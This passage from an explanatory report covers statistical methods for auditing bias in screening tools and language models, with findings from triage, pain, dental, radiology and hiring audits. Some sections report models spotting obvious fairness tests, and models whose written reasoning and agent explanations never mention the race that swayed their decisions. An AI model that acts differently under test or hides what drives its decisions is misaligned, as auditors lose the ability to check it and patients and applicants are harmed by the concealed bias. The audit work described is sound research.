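Sometimes, though, one group has to lose for another to gain. If a care programme has 100 places, giving more of them to Black patients leaves fewer for White patients. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes this kind of loss from the avoidable kind, in which one group loses a place or a correct diagnosis and no other group gains it.

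Even an avoidable loss can be defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled, as a step towards allowing same-sex marriage. They also accept that colleges may have to cut generous funding for men's sport, because few could afford to match it for women. Neither argument applies to cancer screening, because failing to diagnose men does not help women.

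Defenders of parity can answer much of the objection by adding a minimum for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, so that a correction can't push the better-off group below that baseline. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) finds that penalising the gap can reward harm to the better-off group, and that capping the harm to each group can prevent this. Mittelstadt and colleagues would set minimum rates directly, for example by requiring the tool to find at least 85% of ill people in every group.

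The minimum must apply to each group's own rate. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule requiring equal shares of each group to reach an acceptable standard can still level down, because the shares could become equal by falling in every group.

For diagnosis, a minimum rate seems the better rule, because it directly limits how many ill people the tool misses. But if the tool is bad at telling ill women from healthy ones, the hospital may have to scan many healthy women to find 85% of the ill ones, and it may not have enough scanners.

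### Gaps that arise by chance

An auditor measures these rates on a limited number of people, so some of any gap may be luck. Suppose a test includes 100 ill men and 100 ill women, and the tool finds 82 of the men and 78 of the women. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100) = 0.11

The measured gap is therefore 4 points, plus or minus 11. The tool's true detection rate could be 15 points higher for ill men than for ill women, or 7 points higher for ill women. A result of "no significant difference" from this test would be weak evidence that the tool works equally well for both.

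Detecting a true gap of 4 percentage points between the groups' true positive rates with 80% probability would take about 1,600 ill people in each group. The true positive rate is calculated only from people who are ill, so if 5% of patients have the illness, the hospital would need records for more than 30,000 men and as many women.

Smaller groups make the problem worse. Dividing the same 200 ill people by sex, four ethnic groups and three age bands gives 24 subgroups of about eight ill people each, and 276 pairs to compare. Auditors often report the largest difference between any two groups, which is how Ajarra and Basu define the gap in selection rates. With eight ill people in each subgroup, and a tool that would find 80% of illness in every subgroup over the long run, the largest gap would reach 50 percentage points about three times in four by chance.

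Auditors can't ignore small groups, because the errors may be worst there. The chest X-ray models that missed more illness in women and in Hispanic patients often did even worse for Hispanic women. Ferrara proposes using a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. Auditors can then report the smallest gap they could have detected in each group. This also helps with large groups, where a fixed limit on gap size can lead auditors to overlook a real difference.

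Very small groups may have too few cases to show whether a tool works as well for them as for others. Hospitals can pool their results to get more cases, although a tool may perform differently at each site. If the labels contain errors, such as illness that doctors missed, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct those errors.

### Harm outside the model

Measures of group differences usually cover a system's decisions or the recorded outcomes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* criticises them for leaving out the consequences of those decisions, which can differ between people who receive the same decision. *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that an editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* urges hospitals to address biased training data and the setting in which they use a tool, as well as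 the tool's fairness statistics.

The same error can harm a person in one setting and help them in another. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide on penalties, while others use them to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive could mean a longer sentence in the first case and extra support in the second. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would get the same result for both.

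Differences between groups can also arise after the system makes its prediction. Suppose a screening tool flags 80 of every 100 ill people in each of two groups. In one group, 90% of the flagged patients get to their follow-up appointment, so 72 of every 100 ill people receive treatment. In the other, where more people lack transport or can't take time off work, 60% get there, so 48 receive treatment. The tool's true positive rate is the same for both groups, and offering travel help or evening appointments would probably help the second group more than changing the tool's threshold.

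## Testing language models by changing only the person described

The group measures used for screening tools compare a system's flags or scores with a recorded outcome. Often an LLM produces no score, and there is no recorded outcome to compare its output with. A hospital might use one model to rate how urgently patients need care, suggest painkillers and draft referral letters. Its developers didn't train it on a label for any of these tasks, and there may be no threshold to adjust. A fair result on referral letters would also be weak evidence that its painkiller suggestions were fair.

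Stereotype questionnaires don't reliably show whether a model will make biased decisions. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, point out that a model may associate "nurse" with "female" and still make fair hiring recommendations. Another model may do well on a questionnaire but give a different verdict when the applicant's name changes.

Auditors use a swap test, or counterfactual audit, which runs the same case twice with only a personal detail changed. They don't need to know the right decision, only that it should be the same for both people. The test therefore can't detect errors that affect both people equally. For example, a model that recommended too little pain treatment for everyone, to the same degree, would pass.

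### From résumés to prompts

The method comes from labour economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job adverts, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They assigned the applicants' names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain why White-sounding names drew more callbacks.

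Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Because each company received so many applications, the researchers could also identify 23 companies that discriminated, which was not possible in the earlier experiment.

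A swap test of an LLM for emergency care might go like this:

1. Write 200 cases like those the system will handle, leaving a gap for the personal detail.
2. Make two versions of each case, such as "a 45-year-old man" and "a 45-year-old woman", and change nothing else.
3. Send each version to the model as a separate request with the same instructions.
4. Record a decision that is easy to compare, such as whether to order a scan.
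5. Count the cases in which the decision changes, and note whom each change favours.

If the decision changes in 20 of the 200 cases, the flip rate is 10%.

Auditors can easily change more than they intend. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 test prompts in 1,890 groups. The prompts within each group should have differed only in the person's race, but in 1,729 groups other wording differed too. A model's answers to those prompts could differ because of the wording rather than the person's race.

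An audit can also miss bias if it tests only clear-cut cases. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 scenarios. Six scenarios described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and produced almost no bias in any model. All the substantial differences came from the other nine, which were less clear-cut.

### How often a model changes its own answer

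A model can also change its decision when the case stays the same. LLMs usually pick each word partly at random, so one run may recommend a scan and the next may not. The noise floor is the share of decisions that change when an identical case is run again.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a clinical agent's decisions differed between repeated runs of the same case. The agent was an LLM that works through several steps, from triage to prescribing and referral. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Comparing each decision across all 45 pairs of runs per case gave 4,320 comparisons, and the decision differed in 374 of them (8.7%).

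The rate of disagreement ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so an auditor can't estimate one model's noise from another's.

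To see how noise affects a swap test, suppose a model orders a scan with probability p<sub>1</sub> for a man and p<sub>2</sub> for a woman with the same symptoms. Two runs of the man's case disagree if exactly one of them orders a scan, which has a probability of 2p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>). That is the noise floor for his case, and hers has the same form. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

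Expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the noise floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The probabilities differ by 0.1, and the square of that is 0.01, so the expected flip rate is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50.

A high flip rate can be mostly noise, as almost all of the 50% is here. The real difference between men and women is still large. Among 1,000 such patients, the model would order 100 more scans if they were women than if they were men, yet this raises the flip rate by only one percentage point. A flip rate within the noise floor therefore does not show that a model is fair.

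Auditors can also get misleading results if they measure the noise for only one of the two people. If the man's probability is 0.6 and the woman's is 0.7, his noise floor is 48% but the expected flip rate is 46%. The swap would seem to change fewer decisions than chance does, even though the two probabilities differ by ten points.

Basu and Chakraborty changed names and other demographic details in prompts to 11 models. This flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and no more than 4.7% in any of ten fields. They compared these rates with a baseline of about 5%, which they estimated from pairs of prompts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and took the result as a sign that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. The low rate limits the possible harm, because changing 2.2% of decisions can't put one group more than 2.2 percentage points ahead of another. But those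 changes could all favour the same group, and a flip rate doesn't measure their direction.

### Reducing the noise

Most LLMs have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this setting removed all differences between repeated answers to the same prompt in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. A model hosted by an outside company still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Tiny rounding differences can change an answer, and they depend on the hardware and on which other requests the provider processes at the same time.

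*Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared a model's decisions on two types of graphics chip, using a faster but less precise form of arithmetic. Each chip changed some decisions, but often about different people. Of the decisions that changed on at least one chip, only 38% changed on both.

A test at temperature zero can also mislead if the system will run at a higher temperature. Suppose a model always gives the more likely of two answers at zero. Its decision would then change if the probability of recommending a scan rose from 45% to 55%, but not if it rose from 10% to 40%, even though the second shift is larger.

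Another option is to run each case five times and take the majority decision, which removed 39% of the main model's noise. But this too tests a different system from the one being deployed, unless the hospital also plans to take the majority decision from five runs.

### Testing whether the changes favour one group

To detect a consistent disadvantage, an auditor has to look at whom each difference in decisions favors. The exact McNemar test ignores every case in which both people got the same decision and checks whether the remaining cases split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

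Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 cases twice, describing the patient once as a man and once as a woman. The model recommends a scan for only the man in 65 cases and for only the woman in 35. If sex made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about four of every 1,000 such tests, so the result is good evidence that the model favours men. The flip rate, which is the share of cases where the recommendation changes, is 10% here and would also be 10% if the split were 50 to 50.

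The test is unreliable when few decisions change. If only four change, all four would go the same way by chance 12.5% of the time. To expect 25 changed decisions, an auditor would need about 289 cases at a noise floor of 8.7%, or about 1,125 at 2.2%.

The McNemar test can also miss effects that cancel out. A model might order more scans for women than for men with abdominal pain and fewer for women than for men with chest pain, leaving the totals about equal. The auditor can test each type of case separately, but needs enough cases of each. The auditor has to run both versions of each case many times to find out which individual cases are affected.

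### Labels, names and dialect

An auditor can convey a person's race by stating it, choosing a name, writing in a dialect or adding indirect details. Zhang's triage experiment used indirect details such as arrival by ambulance. The choice affects the result because a model may respond differently to each method.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the people who wrote them. Some of the standard tweets were direct translations, such as "I am so happy" for "I be so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

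In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the standard English speakers. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave adjectives whose strongest associations were all positive, but the adjectives they most strongly associated with speakers of the dialect were all negative. Training on human feedback had improved the models' statements about race but not their judgments of the dialect.

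That study's test was unrealistic, since no court would decide a case from one tweet, and its newest model was GPT-4. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three later models on the translated tweets and still found that they rated writers of African American English as less intelligent and more aggressive. The gap grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together. Naming the dialect also made the bias worse. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models are more careful when race is explicit, but naming a dialect in a prompt is different from asking about a racial group.

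In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the largest comparison of demographic cues, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. The prompts conveyed race through an explicit label, a first name, dialect or an earlier conversation with a user from that group.

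The type of cue a prompt used to convey race affected a model's answers more than the race itself. The researchers measured how each cue shifted a model's answers across all the prompts. The shifts had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but only 0.66 between users of the same race with different types of cue.

The tests for racial bias covered nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of them, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue and to do the opposite with another, and the difference was too large to be chance. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. The majority isn't necessarily right, but an auditor using only one cue couldn't detect the disagreement.

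Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. This is how often two of them identified users with Black cues as Black:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

If a model rarely infers race from a name, a test that uses names may find no bias even if the model would treat people differently when their race was clear. The third model, OLMo 2, never identified dialect speakers as Black, but its answers differed more by dialect than those of either other model. It may have been reacting to the wording itself. Speakers of the dialect would get different advice either way, but an auditor couldn't conclude that the model was responding to race.

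### How the format of a test affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated why earlier swap tests had reached opposite conclusions. Lukk had found that models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose their main test before collecting data, then sent 40,726 requests to five recent models.

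The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four candidates. Only the names indicated race and sex. That gave 36 planned comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about two would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. No difference was significant after the correction, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear.

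Ranking also introduced a distortion, because candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This effect was at least comparable to any difference by race or sex. An auditor who always listed White candidates first could mistake it for racial bias.

The models also identified obvious tests. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised tests, which mixed strong and weak applications and balanced the names across them. Without being asked, the models identified these as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

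Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to find out what their study could detect. They measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. After collecting more data on hiring, they could rule out, for hiring but not for lending or triage, a ranking penalty as large as the largest Lukk had reported. The evidence for equal treatment in rankings is therefore stronger for hiring than for the other two fields.

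### What a sound test reports

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) shows why a test needs several names per group. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On a scale from 0 to 10, one model rated the other patients' pain an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the test would have suggested a small bias against White men, even though the difference was mostly specific to his name.

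Auditors should also use the same random seed for both versions of a case where possible. A seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices, so keeping it the same removes some of the noise. Young and Matthews found that this made no difference for half of the 22 configurations in which they could set a seed, including all those with extended reasoning switched on, so auditors should check that it works.

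Using the same seed for both versions of the person also makes the flip rate hard to compare with the noise floor, which comes from runs with different seeds. One model changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of identical reruns but only 5.7% of same-seed swaps, which could suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent. When the swaps used different seeds, the flip rate was 19.3%, close to the noise floor. The report should give flip rates and noise floors measured in the same way, separately for each decision and for both versions of the person.

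As with the group measures, the report should also give the smallest difference the test could have detected. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level, Young and Matthews use:

Smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of cases, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two people's results. If 10% of decisions change, s is about 0.32. A test with 150 cases could then detect a gap of about 7 percentage points, and one with 1,000 cases a gap of about 3 points. Running the same few cases repeatedly does not replace adding more cases, because the results might apply only to those few.

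The report should describe the exact configuration tested, which should be the one the organisation will use. Switching on extended reasoning made one DeepSeek model offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. The wording of the question and the form of the answer can matter too, so *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests the same job qualifications in six decision formats. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found that reordering the possible answers changed up to 73% of some models' choices.

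A hospital's finished product may also add medical guidelines or safety checks, so testing the model alone may not predict how the product behaves. Providers can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the hospital has to repeat the test from time to time. The requests themselves can be cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 responses from commercial services.

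## What tests of language models have found in medicine and hiring

Swap tests of LLMs have given seemingly conflicting results. In one audit, changing a patient's sex and name changed up to 43.8% of a model's triage ratings. In another audit by the same two researchers, none of 1,386 comparisons of pain treatment showed a statistically significant difference by race or sex after correction for the number of tests. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the models and tasks, but much of it comes from what each audit counted and how small a difference it could detect.

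### Emergency care

The best-known medical audit is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*. It tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. The researchers gave each case 32 different patient backgrounds without changing the clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

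The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They were also more likely to recommend invasive treatment or a mental health evaluation for patients labelled as Black or homeless. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

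A sixfold or sevenfold difference can involve many patients or few. If 1 patient in 100 needs a mental health assessment, six times as many is 6 in 100, but if 10 need one, it is 60. The prompts also stated each patient's background, and a patient's sexual orientation can only affect a model's output if the record mentions it.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 short cases from a Boston hospital's emergency records and paired each with a copy that changed only the patient's sex and first name. Five models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The two ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute rates below 5% to chance.

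The study measured the noise floor directly for only one model. Gemini 3 Flash rated 500 cases twice, and its rating changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs. For the other four models, a rough estimate comes from a version of the prompt that left out the patient's name, age and sex. This should make the twins' text identical, so any difference between their ratings was probably noise.

| Model | Flip rate when sex and name change | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed | Women rated less urgent for each man rated less urgent | Extra women rated less urgent, per 1,000 pairs |
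|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −18 |

The last column is calculated from the flip rates and ratios, and a minus sign means more men than women were rated less urgent. For three of the five models, including the one with the 43.8% flip rate, switching the patient's sex and name changed hardly any more ratings than noise apparently did, so the headline range is poor evidence of bias.

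The direction of the changes is much better evidence of bias. DeepSeek rated the woman lower in about 770 pairs and the man lower in about 360, a difference that chance can't explain. Gemini had a weaker bias against women, and Nemotron had a slight bias against men. The differences for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

Chest pain produced the most lopsided results. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Emergency staff are known to underestimate women's heart problems, so the models may have learned this from medical text. But the models' bias doesn't vary with age in the same way as the human bias. Among heart attack patients, younger women have fared worst compared with men. Gemini showed no bias against women under 45, and its ratio rose to 2.13 among patients aged 65 and over.

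DeepSeek would still have passed an audit that only compared groups. Among patients it gave the same urgency rating, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, so its ratings were well calibrated by sex. The shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 points, within the study's 5-point limit. Young and Matthews conclude that group parity, calibration and swap invariance (giving the same answer whoever the patient is) are separate properties that an auditor has to test individually.

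Nemotron is the clearest example, since almost half its ratings changed but its parity gap was only 0.7 points. The parity measure did detect the problem in DeepSeek and Gemini, which had the two largest gaps of the five models and passed because the limit was generous.

None of the five models did the task well. Gemini, the most accurate, matched the hospital's urgency rating in 44.3% of cases. It gave the most urgent rating to 1.6% of patients, while hospital staff gave that rating to 16.8%.

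### Pain treatment

In November 2026, Young and Matthews published their audit of pain treatment, an area where human bias is well documented. In one emergency department study they cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. White patients have also been more likely than others to receive opioids. Earlier researchers found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and sex.

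The main study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, on 50 cases written by clinicians and six that Young and Matthews had drafted with an LLM's help. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, identified by a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. On the clinician-written cases, the models rated pain almost equally for all groups, with a largest difference of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 10.

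The results for opioids are less certain. For 9 of the 238 comparisons on the clinician-written cases, the data could not rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. Young and Matthews first ran a smaller study of four models, which could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician-written cases also offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, and a model that offers opioids to nearly every patient has little opportunity to favour one over another.

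DeepSeek's triage bias, the largest in *EQUITRIAGE*, came to about 4 extra women per 100. The pain audit could not rule out a difference of 5 points in 68 of its 238 comparisons of opioid offers and 120 of its 238 comparisons of high doses. It could therefore have missed a bias as large as DeepSeek's in many of the opioid decisions, though not in the pain ratings, which makes the two audits easier to reconcile.

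Six differences, all favouring Black patients, survived a less strict correction that accounted only for the comparisons within one configuration. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White man got the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

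An early trial run also showed how an audit can accidentally hide a bias. The cases included the patient's own pain score, which two of the four models repeated every time and the others repeated in 83% and 61% of responses. A model that copies the patient's score can't show a bias in its pain ratings, so Young and Matthews removed the score from the cases.

### Dental and radiology images

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. The prompts described the same invented patient for every X-ray, a 42-year-old with private insurance and three weeks of discomfort, and varied only the stated race and sex.

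All three models changed some recommendations depending on the patient's race or sex, and the changes were too consistent to be chance. Claude's recommendations changed on the most questions. GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients than for patients of unstated race, by an average of 0.052 on a scale from 1 (monitoring) to 5 (extraction or surgery). Gemini did the same for Black patients, by 0.026.

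Saravi and colleagues describe these effects as small, since none reached 6% of the distance between two categories. But an average shift of 0.052 would result if five more Hispanic patients in every 100 moved up one step, such as from a filling to a root canal. That rate is close to DeepSeek's 4 extra women per 100. The share of patients affected may therefore be about the same in both studies, even though one reported a ratio above two to one and the other a small fraction of a category.

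Nobody checked which treatments were right, so Saravi and colleagues call the result sensitivity to demographic cues rather than bias. They also found that the three models agreed on a diagnosis for the same X-ray only slightly more often than they would by chance. As in the pain audit, a patient's treatment would depend more on which model was used than on the patient's race.

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models diagnose some groups less accurately. They changed the patient's race and sex in 286 difficult published cases with known answers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed each case from a written description of the images or from the images themselves.

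The study reports ten significant differences by race and four by sex, and concludes that the models are biased. However, it made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex without correcting for multiple testing. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 11 significant differences by race and 4 by sex. GPT-5's accuracy on written descriptions stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% for every combination of race, sex and prompt, which looks more like equal performance than bias.

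Tallies of published studies can therefore exaggerate how common bias is. Saravi and colleagues cite a systematic review in which over 90% of the studies that tested for racial or ethnic bias found it. The radiology study would count as another that found bias.

### Psychiatric history, homelessness and the wording of notes

A model that ignores a patient's race may still react to other parts of the record. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested this using the cases of real emergency patients (*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, UT Southwestern, 2026). According to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), they paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one in each pair had later got worse. They asked several models which patient to see first, then added one detail to the summary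 of the patient who later got worse.

The models picked the right patient much more often than chance when the summaries were neutral. Adding a psychiatric history to a patient's summary turned the models away from that patient in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did so in up to 9.4%. This description had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals that supplied records. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm. Young and Matthews, in their summary of this study, also list homelessness, substance use and age as harmful details.

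An ordinary swap test can't show whether a psychiatric history should affect triage. This design provides more evidence because one patient did deteriorate, so moving that person down the queue was a mistake. But the researchers added the history themselves. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other people, there could be some reason to rank them lower, even though the model was wrong about these patients.

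Comparing wordings avoids that problem. The researchers expressed the same idea in neutral terms, such as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and in stigmatising terms. The stigmatising version did more harm in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

Audits disagree about how homelessness affects models' recommendations, but two report similar results. The models Omar and colleagues tested tended to recommend more care for homeless patients. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, homelessness made 15.6% of triage ratings more urgent. In the same configuration, an active or past substance-use disorder made 19.9% of ratings less urgent. In another configuration, stating the patient's race changed only 3.4% to 4.8% of ratings, and the label "White" changed the most ratings.

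In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral doctors' notes about four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then reworded up to 21 passages to express doubt, blame or contempt, leaving vital signs and test results unchanged. A neutral note might record that a man with sickle cell disease has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioids. The reworded one called him "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently".

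Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four levels of care for each patient. In the sickle cell case, the options ranged from a non-opioid injection to a strong dose of hydromorphone. All nine tended to choose less intensive care after reading stigmatising notes. Rewording a single sentence was enough to change decisions, and rewording more sentences had a larger effect. The scoring treats the most intensive option as best, which won't be true for every patient, but the medical facts gave no reason to choose less intensive care.

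If doctors use stigmatising language more often about one group than another, a model could pass that bias on without reacting to race. A swap test that changed only the patient's race would miss this, because both versions would contain the same stigmatising sentence.

### Teams of models

Some developers have several LLM agents discuss a case before deciding, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this also corrects bias. They used 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of the same model each rated how urgently the patient needed care, then spent two rounds reading some of the others' answers and revising their own. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

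The researchers tested five model families (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) in four team structures. In one structure, every agent read all the others' answers, and in the rest, the agents formed a ring, a chain or a hub with spokes. In all 20 combinations, the team's decisions were more urgent on average for Black patients than for White patients with identical records. They ran each combination three times, and decisions were more urgent on average for Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs, while the gap was exactly zero in the other three.

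The gap was already present before the agents communicated. Working alone, each model changed 6.2% to 10.6% of its ratings when the patient's race changed. Most of these changes rated the Black patient as more urgent. For Llama, 99 did so and 11 rated the Black patient as less urgent. Discussion reduced disagreement among the agents but did not remove the bias. In one case, three of the five agents initially rated the Black patient one level more urgent than the White patient. The other two rated both patients the same, then switched to the majority's rating in the first round of discussion.

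Averaging the 20 combinations shows how little the discussion and the attempted fixes achieved:

| Stage or fix | Average gap, in urgency levels |
|---|---|
| Agents' independent answers | 0.044 |
| Team's decision | 0.044 |
| Team's decision, with the final step told to be fair | 0.045 |
| Team's decision, with race words removed before the final step | 0.044 |
| Team's decision, with every agent told to correct its own bias | 0.071 |

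A gap of 0.044 would result if four or five more Black patients than White patients in every 100 moved up one level.

Fairness instructions and masking failed because they came too late. The final step combined numbers such as urgency ratings, which the patient's race had already affected. Deleting the word "Black" at that point would not change a rating of 2 back to a 3. The agents' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. In a rerun that recorded them, the researchers read 1,983 explanations from pairs of runs that had reached different decisions, and none mentioned race.

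Wang and colleagues also conclude that each model has at least one team structure that amplifies its bias, and that the structure differs between models. The evidence for that is weak. The agents' independent answers cannot depend on the team structure, yet Mistral's gap in those answers varied from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. That variation must be noise, and it exceeds any difference between the structures in the final decisions. The consistent direction across all 20 combinations is much stronger evidence.

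More urgent care for Black patients makes other patients wait, and Wang and colleagues note that unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks of their own. It may still seem a useful correction, since human staff have tended to rate Black patients as less urgent. But the size of the correction here varied with the model, and a hospital that wanted to correct past undertreatment would want to choose that size itself.

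### Hiring

Early audits of LLMs in hiring mostly found the same preference for White applicants that researchers had measured in human employers. Young and Matthews review several of these audits. In one, models writing hiring emails favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, though the result depended on the prompt. Another gave models 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, and White women's names did best. In a third, which used 42 prompt templates and covered more than hiring, Black women's names received the least favourable advice.

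*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models treated job applicants about equally in a simple test with an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then made the task more like real recruitment by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, the models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The gaps appeared in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as in smaller open models.

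The models could do this without a name, by inferring an applicant's race from details such as the college attended. Their written reasoning gave no sign that race had influenced them.

The more recent swap tests by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Basu and Chakraborty found little or no effect. Neither result rules out the bias that Karvonen and Marks reported, because that bias appeared only with realistic context. Similarly, another study in Young and Matthews's review found that the language of a job advert could trigger racial and gender bias in six open models.

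Developers may have trained later models to avoid disadvantaging minorities and women, and overcorrected. That could also explain the more urgent triage of Black patients, but none of these studies tests this explanation. It would not explain why models still judged speakers of African American English more harshly when nobody mentioned race.

An employer therefore can't assume that an LLM shares the biases of human recruiters, or that an audit from last year still applies to the current model. A preference in either direction could expose the employer or its software supplier to a discrimination claim such as the one against Workday.

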